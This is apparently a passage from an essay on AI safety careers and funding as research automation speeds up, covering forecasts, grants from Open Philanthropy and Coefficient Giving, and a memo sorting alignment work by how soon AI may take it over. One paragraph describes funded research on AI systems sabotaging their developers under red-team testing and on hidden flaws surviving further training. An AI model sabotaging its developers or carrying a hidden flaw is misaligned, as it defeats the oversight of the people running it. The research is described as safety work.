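Todd's forecasts were among the faster ones, but several were still too slow. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by December 2027. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and had solved hundreds of other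 important open problems by October. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

That error matters for his career advice because in 2025 he had listed novel conceptual insight and research taste among the hardest things to automate. If he was wrong about conceptual insight, he may also be wrong about research taste.

People who expect taste to last can reasonably reply that mathematicians had already chosen the Millennium problems as important and can check a proof, while a safety researcher has to decide which problems matter with no such list and no proof to settle the answer. In January, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that people who think alignment needs serious taste would probably say that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was nowhere near having it. The results on choosing questions support them so far. But the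 skill they are defending is now narrower than the one Todd described in 2025, and few junior researchers get to use it because senior colleagues usually choose the problems.

AI progress has been faster than most people expected, but slower than one of the most aggressive forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked progress against their own scenario of very rapid AI development and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, or nearer 75% by their July update.

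Todd suggests that when company leaders expect something in six months, people should assume it will take six to 18. Tripling the wait in Clark's forecast, to match the slow end of that range, would move the 60% mark from the end of 2028 to about May 2034. The chance of finishing that five-year PhD before automation would rise from 16% to 54%. Todd based his rule on short-range forecasts, so applying it to an eight-year wait is guesswork. Still, a prospective student who accepts Clark's reasoning could reasonably put the chance anywhere between 16% and 54%.

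## What do funders pay for when they expect automation?

Funders bet money on how long AI safety will need human researchers, much as a student who starts a PhD bets several years. Their grants show what they value, but grants aren't career advice. A funder may pay for a laboratory's computing because nobody else will, and still think most newcomers should learn something else. Most of the money also goes to organisations, which decide whom to hire.

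### What Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research in 21 areas, and more if enough good proposals arrived. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from credits to use commercial AI models to a new research organisation. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had barely thought about the topics to apply.

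Much of the work described in Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to 21 research areas, was experimental. One priority was testing whether safeguards would hold if the AI system they contain tried to sabotage its developers. Applicants had to choose realistic tasks, build a system that used AI to complete them safely, and have a "red team" design the AI's attack. Another suggested project was to repeat a published experiment in which further training had failed to remove a hidden flaw from a model, and see whether small changes altered the result. Both projects call for deep hands-on experience, though AI agents could now do much of the second because the method and the way to measure the result already exist.

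Open Philanthropy set a high bar for conceptual work on AI risk and for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and advised applicants who had a choice to avoid both. This looks like a preference for running experiments over starting research agendas. But Open Philanthropy said its list of research areas leaned towards those its evaluators knew, so the preference may partly reflect what they felt able to judge.

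Open Philanthropy mentioned research automation mainly as a reason to start safety work early. It wrote that human-level AI could speed up progress by doing AI research itself, and added in a footnote that AI assistants might also automate fundamental safety research. Work done now could make the first such assistants more reliable. But none of the 21 areas was the automation of safety research, and Open Philanthropy did not say that it expected to need fewer people to run experiments.

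In 2024, funders of independent researchers told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few promising directions and fewer speculative new agendas. As examples of such directions, yams and colleagues give Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals and the agendas of MATS mentors. Applicants who followed this preference were mostly working on questions someone else had chosen. That was a sensible way to start when the field lacked people to run experiments. It is riskier now, because established directions usually have agreed methods and measures, which make the work easier to hand to an AI agent.

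Open Philanthropy had a separate programme for bringing people into the field. Past grantees included MATS, BlueDot's online courses and ML4Good's in-person bootcamps. Open Philanthropy still wanted to fund new training in technical alignment, but thought other subjects, such as information security at the leading AI companies, might be more neglected.

### Bigger grants and a search for founders

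By September 2026, the funder had become Coefficient Giving and was spending far more. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

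Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gave two reasons. One was shorter timelines, after rapid AI progress and the rise of coding agents. The other was that new donors may soon bring much more money, and organisations need time to grow before they can spend it well. In 2025, the funder also set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Its other AI teams still plan for both early and late arrival, and Coefficient Giving thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if timelines are long.

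Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which pioneered research on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient Giving also encourages grantees to ask for more computing and higher salaries. These grants back leaders whose taste the funder already trusts, but expanding organisations also have to hire managers and people to run experiments. A newcomer would learn more from how grantees divide the money between staff and computing than from the totals, but Coefficient Giving does not give that breakdown.

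Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders through *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to launch ambitious safety initiatives. *About Project Tailwind* points out that aviation has incident investigators and finance has independent auditors, while until recently AI had nothing similar. Coefficient Giving thinks many people could do more good by starting their own projects, especially staff at the leading AI companies. The call is more for experienced people than for beginners, whom Coefficient Giving directs to introductory courses and 80,000 Hours.

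The shortage of founders may be less certain than the funder's efforts suggest. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed about three years of published material on hiring in the field and found no solid evidence that it had too few founders. Existing accounts relied on anecdotes, and Zurek thought the field might have enough potential founders but too little support for them.

Much of the new money depends on the AI industry. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as one of two main channels through which the industry's new wealth is expected to reach charity. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter suggested that funding might matter less in that case. For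 someone planning a career, though, slower AI progress would leave more time for a long apprenticeship but might also remove the money to pay for it.

### Too few people to give the money away

Coefficient Giving says its impact is limited mainly by staff time. Zurek cites an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked as AI safety grantmakers in early 2026. Even if all 60 had worked for Coefficient Giving, its expected $1 billion would come to about $17 million per grantmaker.

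The funder has tried to get more done with its existing staff. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the main investigator. The funder took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Fewer checks speed up decisions about people and plans the funder can judge quickly, but they help less when it has to work out which organisation is missing and persuade someone to start it.

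A grantmaker uses research taste to decide which questions deserve money, whether a plan is the right size and whether the applicants can carry it out, but doesn't have to run the experiments. Fellows in MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* stream do this work at a junior level. They help to investigate grants, scope possible new organisations, pitch neglected projects to researchers and draft parts of future calls for proposals. The stream looks for good judgement, clear communication and evidence of technical knowledge, such as co-authored papers or experience at a safety organisation, though the technical evidence matters slightly less for generalists.

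Advisers disagree about how early someone should try grantmaking. Zurek quotes 80,000 Hours as saying that grantmakers often first become excellent generalists in a specific field. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving says that even junior staff can help develop its technical strategy. Another grantmaker told Zurek that experienced safety people are usually too valuable elsewhere, so it is often better to hire someone young and give them time to learn. That is a reasonable argument for keeping experienced people in other roles, but it doesn't show that inexperienced people judge research well. A bad grant may take years to recognise, so junior grantmakers get feedback as slowly as junior researchers trying to develop research taste.

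### Should funders stop paying for execution?

Africa made a much more direct argument about automation in the March 2026 memo. He published the memo on his own website and named no employer, although he was advising a team that does research and helps decide on grants. The views are his own, and no funder has announced them as policy.

He expects AI to take over a task sooner when the task is well specified, the results are cheap to check and feedback comes quickly. Plenty of training data also helps, while having to combine several fields slows automation down. He uses these properties to sort alignment work into four classes:

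| Class of work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A: specified execution | Run a standard test on a new model | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months |
| B: open-ended work within a field | Design a new test for flattery | On the recent trend, AI handles week-long tasks by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle |
| C: making a vague concern precise | Define deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | AI makes people perhaps twice as productive, with no leap within 18 months |
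| D: strategic judgement | Decide whether a research direction is worth pursuing | People still do most of it after 18 months, and AI probably takes it over last |

Africa wants grants to go to B and C, and his own team to concentrate on C and D. He would still consider hiring people for A if they are unusually good at directing AI models, and possibly if they have thought hard about organising groups. He has low confidence in his recommendation to hire many people with taste.

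Africa's forecast for class A runs from mid-September 2026 to mid-March 2027. Most code changes at Google DeepMind still needed repeated human involvement, which is well short of nearly full automation. But a safety experiment with clear instructions may be easier to automate than work on the company's huge codebase. The forecast could still come true by March, but it looks a little too early.

Africa's forecast for class B may be too slow, partly because of how he converts hours into days. He starts from METR's estimate that AI could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 14.5 hours, which he says may be too high. In his middle case, that length doubles every 129 days, reaching about 43 hours at the start of October 2026 and 114 hours at the start of April 2027. He describes these as about two days and four to five days, which is right only for 24-hour days. In eight-hour working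 days, they are more than five days and about 14 days. His assumptions therefore imply week-long tasks by October 2026, well before the mid-2027 date he gives.

An AI that can complete a long task may still not do so reliably without help, and OpenAI's agents often needed help even with tasks that would take a person a day or less. But Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best model planned experiments more efficiently than human experts, which suggests that AI is quickly becoming able to do parts of class B.

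About half of the 18 months for C and D has passed. So far, people still seem better at choosing questions, which supports the forecast for D. C is harder to check because Africa had almost no measurements of it to begin with. The results give funders a reason to be cautious about paying for pure execution, but also weaken the case for treating all of class B as a safe investment.

### Are generalists scarcer than researchers?

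Coefficient Giving is still paying to bring beginners into the field. Kairos (2026), an organisation that runs research training and supports university groups, announced $50 million from the funder for two years of work. Kairos used to estimate that its most promising participants would take one to three years to have an impact. It now estimates five to nine months, mainly because people feel more urgency and move into the work sooner, some by dropping out of university. The new estimate shows that people are starting earlier, but it is weak evidence of how good their research is.

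Kairos is also putting more effort into people who don't do research. In April 2026, Topaz, agucova and Bates argued in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* that the field most lacks programme managers, operations staff, founders and others who can run projects. They estimated that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while about seven programmes for other work would train around 300. They wrote that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may attract hundreds of applicants, at most five of whom meet the core requirements. They also thought AI might automate safety research sooner than most other work.

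The best objection is that the field may mainly lack experienced people, whatever their job. Zurek reports the same shortage of senior supervisors that employers described to MATS, and says research managers are particularly hard to find. So a surplus of applicants for junior research posts doesn't show that researchers in general are easier to find than generalists. Zurek's evidence comes largely from MATS and a few other organisations, so it doesn't show which shortage is worse. Topaz and colleagues themselves avoid claiming that generalists have more impact than researchers.

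Employers' requirements may also make generalists look scarcer than they are. Many employers want people who already know AI safety well, because someone running a small programme has to make strategic decisions every week. A reader of Zurek's review replied that environmental, labour and other movements employ tens of thousands of people with field-building experience. If they can learn enough about AI safety on the job, part of the shortage comes from where employers recruit.

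Generalist work is also exposed to automation. Kairos received 6,000 applications for one round of its research programme, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and says the increase has forced it to automate large parts of its operations and screening. It is still hiring, and planned to grow from 12 people to 18 by the end of 2026. But a newcomer who chooses operations expecting AI to automate research first should look for work that involves managing people or deciding what to do, since AI is already taking over some routine administration.
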